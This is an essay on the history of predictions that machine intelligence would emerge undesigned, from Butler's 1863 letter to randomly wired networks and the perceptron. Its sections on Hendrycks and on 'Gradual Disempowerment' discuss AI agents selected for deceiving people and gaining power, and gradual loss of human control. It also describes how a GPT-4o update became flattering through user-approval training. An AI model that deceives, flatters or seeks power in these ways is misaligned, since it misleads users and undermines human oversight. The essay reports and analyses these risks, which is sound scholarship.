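# Predictions That Machine Intelligence Would Arise Without Being Designed, 1863–2026

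## What it means to predict an intelligence nobody designed

Since 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines were evolving, writers and scientists have predicted that intelligence would appear in machines without anyone designing it. They have expected it to come from competition among machines, circuits wired at random, programs left to evolve, very large communication networks, trained neural networks and, most recently, groups of AI programs that exchange messages. Others have answered that nobody could build an intelligence without first understanding one. The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides have used the same words for different claims.

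Suppose a national telephone network begins to think. Nobody designed its thoughts, and its engineers built it to carry calls. Now suppose an engineer trains a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers) on pairs of French and English sentences until it translates. Nobody wrote the rules by which it translates, so it too might pass for intelligence without a designer, but the engineer wanted translation, picked the sentences and built the procedure that produced it.

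The thinking telephone network would be an *unintended intelligence*, one that appears in a system nobody built to be intelligent. The translator is a *grown intelligence*, because its makers wanted it and designed the process that produced it but did not write its contents. An *unplanned ability* is a skill that a system's makers neither aimed at nor forecast, such as arithmetic in a language model trained to continue text. Evidence that one of these can arise is often poor evidence that another can. For example, a neural network that translates well shows that training works, but it barely changes the odds that a telephone exchange could come to think.

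Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) make a similar distinction in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, using a quartz crystal as an example. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure, a collective property of its silicon and oxygen atoms that was never a target of design, learning or selection. They contrast this with engineered systems, which people design or train to produce a particular behaviour. The thinking telephone network would belong in the same category as quartz.

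### Weak and strong emergence

Emergence means behaviour of a whole system that is not written into any of its parts and is hard to foresee from them. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the example of a fridge magnet. Each electron in the metal acts as a tiny magnet. Billions of them together have a critical temperature, around 450°C, that no single electron has. Below it, they line up and the whole piece becomes magnetic. Above it, the alignment breaks up and the magnetism disappears.

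Philosophers use the word "emergent" in two senses, which Chalmers (2002) set side by side in *Varieties of Emergence*. A phenomenon is *weakly* emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, but someone could still deduce it from them. It is *strongly* emergent when nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. His standard case of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Shapes called gliders crawl across the grid. They are not written into the rules, yet anyone who works through the rules cell by cell will get them. Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, defines a weakly emergent property as one that an observer can derive only by simulating the system step by step. He considers strong emergence scientifically irrelevant,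 while Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of it, consciousness.

*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) notes that authors do not always use *weak* and *strong* in the same way. Some authors also make emergence depend on what the observer knows. Damper, in *Emergence and Levels of Abstraction*, gives a good reason not to define emergence by surprise. The linguist George Zipf discovered that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first. He thought this pattern was a sign of an intelligent principle of least effort, absent from inanimate nature. Benoit Mandelbrot then showed that text typed by hitting keys at random follows the same law, and a later proof needed only elementary probability. Zipf had inferred intelligence from a pattern that can arise without it, and anyone who sees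 signs of thought in a large network risks making the same mistake.

Most of the predictions require only weak emergence. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, it is a matter of behaviour, and a machine's behaviour follows from its parts and their connections, however long the derivation. Predictions that a network will become *conscious* are harder to defend. If Chalmers is right, no inspection of the circuits could settle whether it had happened.

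One can expect an undesigned intelligence to arise, even though it is by definition hard to foresee, because expecting an outcome doesn't require being able to derive it. Evolution produced intelligent animals without anyone planning them, so a person may reasonably expect a similar process to do it again while having no idea what the result would look like inside. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two processes are.

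### The mechanisms behind the predictions

*Selection* requires things that get copied, variation among them, and differences in how often each variant gets copied. The variants that get copied more become common. Darwin's theory explains the design of living things this way, with no designer or overall controller. The computer designer Danny Hillis extended the idea beyond biology in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), where he imagined apes that imitate one another's cries. Catchy "songs" spread, and some come to fit particular moods or activities. An ape that listens can now learn that another ape has found food, so apes with better memories for songs do better, and brains and songs improve together. Hillis asked his readers to take this as a story, not a theory. In the story, the songs spread at first without being any use to the apes. Selection favours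 whatever gets copied, so it will produce intelligence only where intelligence helps with the copying.

*Self-organisation* is order that arises from the interaction of parts without a plan for the whole. *Learning* also produces order that nobody wrote down, and early builders of randomly wired networks hoped for both at once. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules generate a complex structure, as in a crystal, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system extracts structure from a complex environment, as brains and trained networks do. A learning network, unlike a crystal, needs examples, and whoever supplied them deserves part of the credit when it succeeds.

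The standard method of training a neural network is *gradient descent*. A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by a single adjustable number, the weight *w*. It is trained on one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error, or how fast it changes as *w* changes, is given by calculus as 2 × input × (output − target) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. The slope is negative, so raising *w* lowers the error. The training program moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, here one tenth, so *w* becomes 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The output is now 5.2 and the squared error 0.64. The next two steps take *w* to 2.92 and then 2.984, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3.

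Nobody typed in the 3, but somebody chose the example, the measure of error and the size of the step, so a trained network counts as grown rather than unintended. Large networks have billions of weights, and the training program computes a slope for each. Engineers can print out every resulting weight, but they don't know what most of them do.

*Critical size* is the claimed number of parts or connections above which a network would begin to think. Hillis called the idea seductive because it offers a way to build intelligence without understanding it, but complained that it gives a builder no guidance and doesn't explain why the network would work. Real thresholds of this general kind exist, and Rizi's example is a set of points joined at random. With few links, the points form only small clusters, but once the average passes one link per point, one "giant component" contains a sizeable share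 of them. Above this threshold, in a very large network, the share *S* in the giant component satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*), where *c* is the average number of links per point. For a million points, the largest cluster has some tens of members at *c* = 0.5 and about 800,000 at *c* = 2. This is the best mathematical support for the idea of a critical size, but it doesn't show that a network above the threshold would think.

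The remaining mechanism is *exchange among many agents*. In current AI, an agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sometimes sending messages to other agents. Ants are the usual model. Each ant lays a chemical trace and responds to the traces of others, and the colony gathers food efficiently though no ant directs it. The result of such exchange depends on feedback between the members and the whole. According to the classification in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a mixture of reinforcing and inhibiting signals usually settles the system into an equilibrium, while signals of only one kind make it unstable. The mechanism could therefore produce a group more capable than its members, or a runaway collective reaction.

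### How to judge a prediction

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as any statement that narrows what we expect of the future. This includes conditional claims (if A, then B) and negative ones, such as the claim that machines will never think. To separate the useful predictions from the rest, we can ask whether the author named a mechanism, a threshold or other condition for it to start working, and a date, and whether any observation would have shown the author to be wrong.

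Someone who predicts that a network will think once it is complex enough has named a mechanism of sorts, but can dismiss any network that fails to think as too simple. A number helps only if the author says what it represents. Hillis estimated that an intelligent machine would need about a billion bits of storage, give or take a factor of a hundred, and said that the computers of 1988 could already hold that much. He meant this as a requirement for intelligence and did not claim that a machine with a billion bits would start to think, so the many machines that have passed that mark without thinking do not count against him.

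Where an author left a claim vague, Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting the most reasonable version that evidence could refute. The philosopher John Lucas, for example, argued that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (a formula that in effect states its own unprovability). Armstrong and Sotala reduce this to the weaker claim that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it. They take a similar approach to another impossibility result, that no intelligence can do better than average in every conceivable circumstance. This result is compatible with a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet. They warn that a critic using this method can exaggerate a view he dislikes and narrow one he favours without saying so.

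Predictions also differ in what their authors intended. A *forecast* is a claim that something will happen, and is wrong if that does not happen. A *warning* is a claim that something will happen unless people act. If they act and it does not happen, the warning may still have been right, so warnings are harder to refute. *Satire* exaggerates to make a point about the present, and Butler's writing on machines is at least partly satire. *Fiction* does not commit its author to any claim, but a story can describe a mechanism in more detail than many forecasts do, and the idea of a telephone network waking up is best known from a short story by Arthur C. Clarke. Satire and fiction cannot come true or false in the way a forecast can, but they can be early statements of an idea that someone later proposed seriously.

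### The record of dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also examined predictions that did give dates. Their database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor gave a range. Predicted dates were often fifty years apart. About a third of the predictions classed as expert (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were similar to those of the rest. The data gave little support to a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be used to test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

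The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts did no better than laymen, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that a column they had apparently read as "is this person an expert?" recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, among others, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was an error. *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by the research group AI Impacts, sorted the predictors by occupation and did find differences. For predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do the range of mental tasks that people do) and 2051 among other AI researchers. These medians come from only 13 and 16 people, so they are imprecise.

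After the correction, the tendency to predict AI a couple of decades ahead is weaker but still present. In Armstrong's recount for Grace, 36% of all the predictions placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead, but the share was 54% among AGI researchers and 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions, shows that people before and after 2000 placed AI similarly far ahead, apart from six very early and unusually optimistic predictions. It also shows that people who volunteer a prediction in public name dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. Nearly every prediction in this history was volunteered.

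Researchers have since gathered many more opinions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that experts' estimates of the time until AGI are falling and that the heads of AI companies expect it in two to five years. If this continues, forecasts will no longer follow the old pattern of placing AGI a constant number of years away. Company heads may have a reason to predict an early arrival because they need to raise money, which the review takes into account.

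For intelligence that nobody designs, the most useful part of Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is probably its distinction between "grind", progress that comes from work and money and is fairly easy to extrapolate, and "insight", which is almost impossible to schedule. Many of the predictions that gave dates relied on grind alone. Their premise was that AI would follow once computers reached some key level, often the number of operations or connections in a brain. Such an argument holds only if its author has shown that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that this step was often missing. People who believe intelligence will arise at a critical size need this step most, because their whole case is that size can substitute for understanding.

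## Machines that evolve through their users: Samuel Butler and his successors, from 1863

The oldest of these predictions relies on people selecting among machines while hardly noticing that they do so. On 13 June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Butler was 27, a Cambridge graduate who had emigrated to farm sheep and had read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) soon after he arrived. He argued that people were themselves building the creature that would succeed mankind as master of the earth.

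The comparison between machines and species was in print before Butler took it up. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, traces it to the American botanist Asa Gray. In July 1860 Gray wrote that if boats could breed, people would choose the best sorts for each use, and the primitive boat would branch into the skiff, the sloop and other kinds. Gray made the comparison to explain animals, while Butler was interested in what the machines themselves would become.

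### The argument of the letter

In the text printed in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection, Butler begins by claiming that all machines descend from the lever. He cites the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, as evidence that machines have developed much faster than any line of animals. He assumes that inventors supply the variation. In his account, "subservience to the use of man" determines which variants survive, because people keep and multiply the machines that serve them and drop the rest.

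Machines also inherit features from their predecessors, including useless ones. When a friend who saw the manuscript asked for an example, Butler pointed to the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad, flat base there so smokers could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it. By Butler's time the base had shrunk to a stub with no function, but pipe-makers still copied it.

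Reproduction is the hardest step. Butler admits that machines depend on people to reproduce, but he observes that machinery already helps to make machinery. He thinks machines may eventually breed unaided, because people would like nothing better than to see two steam engines produce a third. A few sentences earlier, though, he says the work of reproducing machines will always remain in human hands, so he had not quite made up his mind. He adds that more people spend their lives tending machines every year, and that giving machines up gets harder.

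In Butler's account, machines could develop a kind of intelligence without anyone intending it. A mill owner, for instance, buys a better engine because it saves coal, and an engineer improves its speed regulator because mill owners will pay for a better one. Butler expected many such improvements to give machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect has done for people.

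Butler then predicts that machines will keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and will treat them kindly because the machines will need them. In the last paragraphs he abruptly demands the destruction of every machine. He says that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection proves that human servitude has already begun.

### Limbs, clover and the struggle for custom

Two years later, back in England, Butler attacked his own letter in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, a drunken piece of night work), which the *Press* printed on 29 July 1865. He called it a mistake to treat machines as creatures and expect their triumph. He argued that a machine is an extra limb that its owner can put down, and so has no reason to overthrow him. He described man as a "machinate mammal" whose umbrella is an organ and whose pocket-book holds part of his memory. Our ancestors added such limbs to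 their bodies, he wrote, and natural selection preserved them. On this view the competitors are people equipped with machines, whereas in the 1863 letter they were machines competing for customers.

Butler worked out the hostile view most fully in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel describes a hidden country whose people have destroyed their modern machinery, and the chapters summarise the treatise that persuaded them. Its fictional author answers the obvious objections in turn.

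One objection is that machines cannot reproduce. The Erewhonian replies that a reproductive system is simply a system for reproduction. Red clover cannot set seed until a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover does not reproduce, and people may do for engines what bees do for clover. A machine also does not have to copy itself. *Babbage Meets Darwin* explains that Butler points to ant colonies, where only some members breed, and compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" whose parts come from many specialised machines. This answers the objection well by establishing that a thing can have descendants through the labour of another species, though clover gains no power over bees from their help.

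The Erewhonian answers the objection that machines merely serve people by arguing that machines advance through service. Animals improve by struggling with one another, and machines, which cannot struggle, have got people to do it for them, he says. A manufacturer who stops improving his machinery falls behind competitors who keep improving theirs, and may be ruined. He believes he is choosing among machines, but the market is also selecting among manufacturers, and it keeps those who choose as the machines "require".

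The treatise also answers the objection that engines are not conscious. The author says that a mollusc has little consciousness and that the earth once held none, so its absence in today's machines does not guarantee that machines will never develop it. This shows that consciousness can arise where there was none, but gives no reason to expect it from improvements to steam engines. The Erewhonians are persuaded anyway and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after arguing at length over a mangle used by washerwomen.

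### How far Butler meant it

Several reviewers took the chapters for mockery of Darwin, which alarmed Butler. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines would supplant mankind "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurdity plausible. According to the editors' note to that letter, his real target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which argued from the order of nature to the government of God. Butler hinted at this in the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, in a remark about the "specious misuse of analogy".

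Butler had reasons to play the idea down, though. He revered Darwin, who in 1863 had sent an earlier dialogue by Butler to an English editor and praised its clear account of the theory. Darwin did not know who had written it. Butler visited Darwin's home in May 1872, and in a letter of 30 May he joked that the new preface cleared him of "having intended no villainy by the machines". But he had rewritten the argument twice in nine years, which suggests he took it seriously.

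Butler was more serious about the idea of machines as limbs. "Lucubratio Ebria" opens with a narrator drinking hot whisky, but in a letter reproduced by Darwin Online, Butler said he had written the piece with deliberation, "upon tea, not upon whiskey". In 1901 he recalled that this view of machines had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed. He had also come to dispute Darwin's account of evolution, and put the question in the title of *Luck, or Cunning, as the Main Means of Organic Modification?* (1887), one of four books that Allen (2023) reviews in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*. Butler favoured cunning, and machines fit that theory better than Darwin's because their variations come from inventors trying to solve problems.

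*Babbage Meets Darwin* treats the speeches in *Erewhon* as representative of Butler's own thinking. His letter to Darwin makes it hard to accept that he believed in the machines' final victory. He wrote satire, so it would be unfair to count him as a failed forecaster, but the mechanism he described can still be right or wrong.

### Marshall's wheels and Eliot's silent parliament

Butler never explained how a useful machine would come to think. Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of neoclassical economics, tried to explain it around 1867 in "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a small discussion society in Cambridge. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes Marshall's imagined machine as having sensors, moving parts and many internal wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a loose band. If one of them turns again, the band tends to drag the other round, and each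 repetition tightens the band.

If one wheel turns when the machine senses a flame and another turns when it pulls back its arm, then after enough burns the sight of the flame alone will turn the second wheel and withdraw the arm. Psychologists now call this associative learning. Marshall added feedback from good and bad results, and a second layer of machinery, the "cerebrum", that let the machine work through a series of future events before acting.

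Marshall also imagined that the machines could breed. Their offspring would vary slightly by accident, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would run longest, so natural selection would operate "in full". Unlike the machines in Butler's letter, they would not depend on customers to survive. Marshall thought that a very powerful machine might discover laws unknown to people and dig for coal where nobody had looked. He built no such machine, and the paper remained unpublished until 1994.

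In *Shadows of the Coming Race*, from the novelist George Eliot's last book (1879), the narrator's friend Trost insists that machines are extensions of the human body and will stop when people stop. The narrator replies that every invention has effects its inventor did not foresee. He says a machine may eventually feed itself, repair itself and reproduce by budding, "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result". Natural selection would then drive out people, already weakened by idleness or overwork.

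Eliot's narrator imagines a parliament of machines with excellent manners and infallible logic, in which no member is aware of anything, and calls consciousness an "idle parasite" on events. Eliot thus separates reasoning from consciousness, which Butler had not done. Selection can favour a machine for what it does, but it cannot favour consciousness if consciousness makes no difference to what the machine does. Eliot does not endorse the prediction either, since her narrator says that nobody really holds the premises. Butler believed she had copied *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she knew Darwin and the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and could have reached the idea without Butler.

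### From Turing to Hendrycks

Butler's conclusion that machines would take control reached computing before his idea that the market would drive their evolution. Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He proposed a machine that would learn from experience under a teacher. Once machines could think, he said, they would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. But Turing's machines become intelligent through education, as their makers intend, and the market plays no part.

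Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, returned to the role of the market in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies and armed forces under competitive pressure will hand work to AI agents and keep the agents that bring them success. The traits that bring success may include deceiving people and gaining power. Like Butler's manufacturer, a company that holds back risks losing to one that does not. Hendrycks offers this as a warning and proposes countermeasures, including limits on what AI agents may do and institutions that make cooperation advantageous.

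Unlike Butler, he does not need selection to produce intelligence, because engineers are already trying to produce it. The AIs in his argument are therefore grown intelligences. He argues that nobody designs their character as a population or the power they end up with.

### Whether AI products meet the conditions for selection

Hendrycks relies on the usual conditions for selection, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: variation, inheritance and unequal rates of copying. None of these requires genes or living bodies, and researchers have built self-copying computer programs that satisfy all three.

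How fast a variant spreads depends heavily on its copying advantage. If it has a share *p* of the population and leaves *r* copies for every one its rival leaves, each round multiplies its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *r*. A variant that starts with 1% of the population needs about 48 rounds to reach half if it has a 10% advantage (*r* = 1.1), but only seven if *r* = 2.

Poor inheritance can cancel the advantage. If one in ten of the variant's copies loses the favoured trait, the variant leaves only 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 copies that keep the trait for each copy its rival leaves. The variant's share then shrinks, even though customers still prefer it.

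AI products vary, since companies sell competing models in successive versions and customers add their own instructions and tools. Inheritance is less straightforward. A company can copy a finished model exactly, but selection can't favor one identical copy over another. The important differences appear between versions, and engineers may train a new version from scratch. The code, much of the data and the developers' habits carry over, and sometimes engineers train the new model on the old one's answers. A trait can be lost between versions. A competitor can also copy it within months, whereas traits rarely pass between animal species.

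Copying does depend on success, since a popular model runs on more machines and earns money for its successor. The history of GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows both the strength and the limits of this effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users excessively. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' approving and disapproving clicks, which had weakened other signals that held flattery in check. Users' approval had thus helped produce flattery that nobody had asked for, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o itself to make way for a new model, then restored it for paying customers after users protested.

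So the conditions hold, but only loosely and over few generations. Selection should favour whatever gets a product copied, including low cost, a pleasing manner and being hard to give up. It favours intelligence to the extent that customers pay for it. Hendrycks's claim that it will favour selfish systems needs further support, because customers do not knowingly buy a system that works against them. Deception is the most likely exception, because customers cannot reject a system for a fault they have not noticed.

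### Breeders and the sum of their choices

The main objection is that people choose machines deliberately, so the right comparison is with a breeder, not with blind nature. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, an American theosophical newsletter raised this objection in 1910 against the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who had described machines and organisms as evolving towards a more efficient use of energy. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make the same objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to Hendrycks. They grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection. But people with foresight do the selecting, and they may prefer docile and obedient systems, as farmers preferred docile cattle. Boudry and Friederich would worry about AIs that had "gone feral" and were reproducing without supervision.

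Butler saw the difference himself, remarking in his note on the tobacco pipe that human selection acts more promptly than natural selection and, unlike nature, makes mistakes. Darwin supplied the better answer in the *Origin*. Alongside the breeder with a plan, he described "unconscious" selection, in which each owner keeps and breeds from his best dogs. Over generations the owners alter the breed without intending to.

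Owners of machines are often in the same position. Each can choose which system to buy, but none can choose the combined result of everyone's purchases, and an owner who refuses a profitable system may only lose business to a competitor. This defeats the simple version of the objection, that deliberate choice at every step guarantees a result somebody wanted, but it does not show that the result is beyond control. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each manufacturer had an interest in continuing to sell them. The Erewhonians also stopped their machines. Whether breeders stay in charge therefore depends on whether they still make the choices and whether they can reach an agreement and enforce it.

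Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues concentrate on that last point in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose the influence that came with being needed, and their votes and purchases have less effect. This can happen even if no AI seizes power or wants it. The losses reinforce one another, since those with economic power can shape both politics and culture.

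Butler's most comforting premise was that machines would treat people well because they could not feed, repair or reproduce themselves without human help. Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to that good treatment when the help is no longer necessary. Their argument is harder to refute than Hendrycks's because it does not depend on selection producing any particular kind of mind. But it assumes that AI can replace people across most of the economy, and that people who see their influence shrinking will fail to defend it while they still have some.

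### What Butler got right and wrong

Butler was right that a species of machine can multiply through human labour, and that people can come to depend on machines through a series of individually sensible purchases. He also noticed that machines can advance without getting bigger. He wrote that the watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day replace clocks altogether. His observation gives some reason to doubt the later hope that a network would think if it were big enough.

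Butler's account of where machine intelligence would come from has held up less well. The machines that now translate and converse exist because people set out to make machines do these things, whereas Butler expected intelligence to develop from steam-engine regulators as a by-product of the demand for power. He also drew his family tree of machines too much like an animal's. Engineers combine parts from unrelated machines, so one machine may have dozens of ancestors in different "species".

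Butler called the machines' supremacy "simply a question of time", but he gave no date for it and no threshold that a machine would cross on the way, so no number of machines that stayed under human control could have proved him wrong. The larger problem is that he did not explain how selection for usefulness would produce thought. Selection by customers makes looms faster and cheaper, but a loom can improve in both respects for centuries without beginning to think. Butler needed to say which tasks cannot be done well without thinking, and why anyone would buy the earlier machines that did them badly.

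## Randomly wired networks that were to organise themselves, 1948–1969

Butler did not explain how a machine could come to think without anyone writing out its thoughts. Alan Turing proposed an answer in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote in the summer of 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London. His method was to connect many simple parts at random and then train the resulting network. He suggested that a newborn child's cortex is an "unorganised machine" of this kind, and that upbringing organises it. The report did not appear in print until 1968. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, found no mention of his networks in the work of the people who built similar ones in the meantime.

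Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain* supports Turing's picture with the biological argument that DNA cannot hold enough information to fix the position and connections of every neuron. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, which is far too few to list the connections of roughly 86 billion neurons, since identifying the target of one connection takes about 36 bits. But a genome can also hold rules, such as "connect each cell to its neighbours", which produce a lot of order from very few bits, so the brain's wiring may be far from random even though heredity does not specify each connection.

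### Turing's unorganised machines

The simplest of Turing's networks, the A-type, consists of identical units that are either on or off. Each unit takes signals from two others chosen at random. At each tick of a central clock, it turns off if both signals were on at the previous tick, and otherwise it turns on. This operation is called NAND, for "not and". Any logical operation can be built from NAND units, so a big enough A-type network contains the units needed for any calculation. However, its connections can't be changed, so nobody can teach it anything.

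In the B-type, Turing put a small switch into every connection. Each switch contains two units that feed each other, so it holds its setting until something outside changes it. In one setting, the switch turns "on" into "off" and vice versa. In the other, it sends a constant "on", which cuts the connection because a NAND unit with one input always on responds only to its other input. An outsider trains the network by setting the switches, and Turing described this as interference "mimicking education".

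Turing claimed that a B-type network with enough units and enough time would do any required job, and could even become a universal machine, which can carry out any calculation given the right instructions. He left out the proof, and Copeland and Proudfoot point out that the claim is false for the network he described. When neither of its connections is cut, a B-type unit receives the reverse of two signals, so it turns on if at least one of the original signals was on. In a network of such units, turning on an extra input can never turn the output off. But *exclusive or* (XOR) gives "on" only when exactly one of two inputs is on, so turning on the second input must turn the output off. Copeland and Proudfoot repair the design by putting two switches in a row on each connection, so the two reversals cancel out. Two decades later XOR became the standard example of what a perceptron could not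 compute.

Even with the repair, the trainer had to find good settings for the switches, and Turing had no procedure for doing so. A network with 1,000 switches has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible settings, a number with 302 digits. The obstacle was this search, not a shortage of units. Copeland and Proudfoot cite a 1992 proof that a network of at most 1,058 units, of a somewhat different kind, can simulate a universal machine with a finite memory. The mathematicians who proved it, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag, worked out the connections themselves.

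Turing also experimented with reward and punishment. His P-type machine was a table of instructions, most of them blank. When the machine reached a blank, it made a provisional entry at random. A "pleasure" signal made all the provisional entries permanent, and a "pain" signal erased them. Working on paper, Turing turned a P-type machine with an external memory into a universal machine. But he called the method "perhaps a little disappointing" because it required so much intelligence from the trainer and was not how anyone teaches a child.

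Alan Turing wanted to program a network and its "teaching policies" into an electronic computer, leave them running, and come back later to check its progress, like an inspector of schools. In 1948 the only suitable computer was a tiny prototype in Manchester. By the time he had a better one, he had moved on to studying biological growth.

### The homeostat and the value of partial success

In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist in Gloucester, finished building the homeostat, a machine that needed no teacher. It consisted of four electrical units, each with a needle attached to a suspended magnet. Currents from all four units pushed each magnet to one side or the other, so a movement in one unit disturbed all the rest. With some strengths of current the needles came to rest near the middle, while with others they swung to the ends of their range and stuck there.

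Each unit also had a rotary switch with 25 positions, to which Ashby had assigned random values. If a needle strayed too far, the switch moved to the next position and changed the strengths of the currents. The four units together had 25<sup>4</sup> = 390,625 combinations, and they stepped through them until they reached a stable one. Ashby called this *ultrastability*. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, which rewrites a chapter of his 1952 book, stresses that the machine could adapt to constraints its designer had never specified. For example, when Ashby joined two of the needles so that they had to move together, the homeostat searched until it was stable again.

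This kind of search is practical with four units, but Ashby saw that it would be hopeless with thousands if they all had to succeed at once. Suppose each of 1,000 parts has an even chance of succeeding at every trial, and a trial takes one second. If all of them must succeed in the same trial, the average wait is 2<sup>1000</sup> seconds, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, while the universe is less than 10<sup>18</sup> seconds old.

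If the parts take turns, and each stays fixed once it succeeds, a part needs two trials on average and the whole job takes about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. If all the parts try at once, and each stops when it succeeds, the job is much faster, taking about 11 rounds on average. About 500 parts are still wrong after the first round, 250 after the second and only one after the tenth.

The saving depends on two conditions. First, a part that is right must stay right while the others are still changing. The homeostat does not ensure this, because every unit acts on every other. In simulations, homeostats with more units take longer to settle, and those with fewer connections settle sooner. Ashby concluded that a brain must consist of loosely joined subsystems that can adapt more or less separately. Second, something must register that a part is right before the whole works. A combination lock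 does not show when three of its four digits are correct, so a thief has to try up to 10,000 combinations. If the lock clicked at each correct digit, he would need at most 40 tries. The same arithmetic applies to evolving computer programs, which researchers began to try in the 1950s.

Ashby went further and claimed that every isolated system whose present state determines its next one selects among its states, because it moves towards equilibrium and equilibria resist change. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls parts of this an overstatement, since some chaotic systems pass through practically all their possible states without settling, but he thinks Ashby "was on to something". The bigger difficulty for machine intelligence is that stability is a very modest goal. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the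 fire, which moves when someone disturbs it, gets comfortable and falls asleep again. Ashby had also decided how far the homeostat's needles could move, and so what counted as success.

### Farley and Clark's simulation

Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, working at MIT, were the first to carry out the kind of experiment Turing had planned, although they do not seem to have known about his report. In 1954 they simulated a randomly connected network on a digital computer. Their networks had at most 128 units and learned to tell simple patterns apart. They also found that destroying a random selection of up to a tenth of a trained network's units did not harm its performance.

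Farley and Clark called their network a self-organising system, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits them with the term. Another of Shalizi's notebook pages, *self organization*, traces it to Ashby in 1947 and notes that the 1954 paper refers to him. The network did not organise itself quite as the term suggests, because Farley and Clark had written the procedure that altered it.

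The important change from Turing's design was that their connections had adjustable strengths, or weights. Copeland and Proudfoot explain that setting a switch in a B-type network is a "savage all-or-nothing shift", whereas a training program can change a weight slightly and approach the right value gradually. Because the changes are small, a correction for one pattern also need not erase what the network has learned about the others.

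### How the perceptron learned

The best known of these networks was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, with money from the US Navy. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, objected to models of the brain that worked only if every connection was in the right place. He assumed that the brain's most important networks are largely random at birth and differ from one individual to the next, and he used probability theory to work out what such a network could learn.

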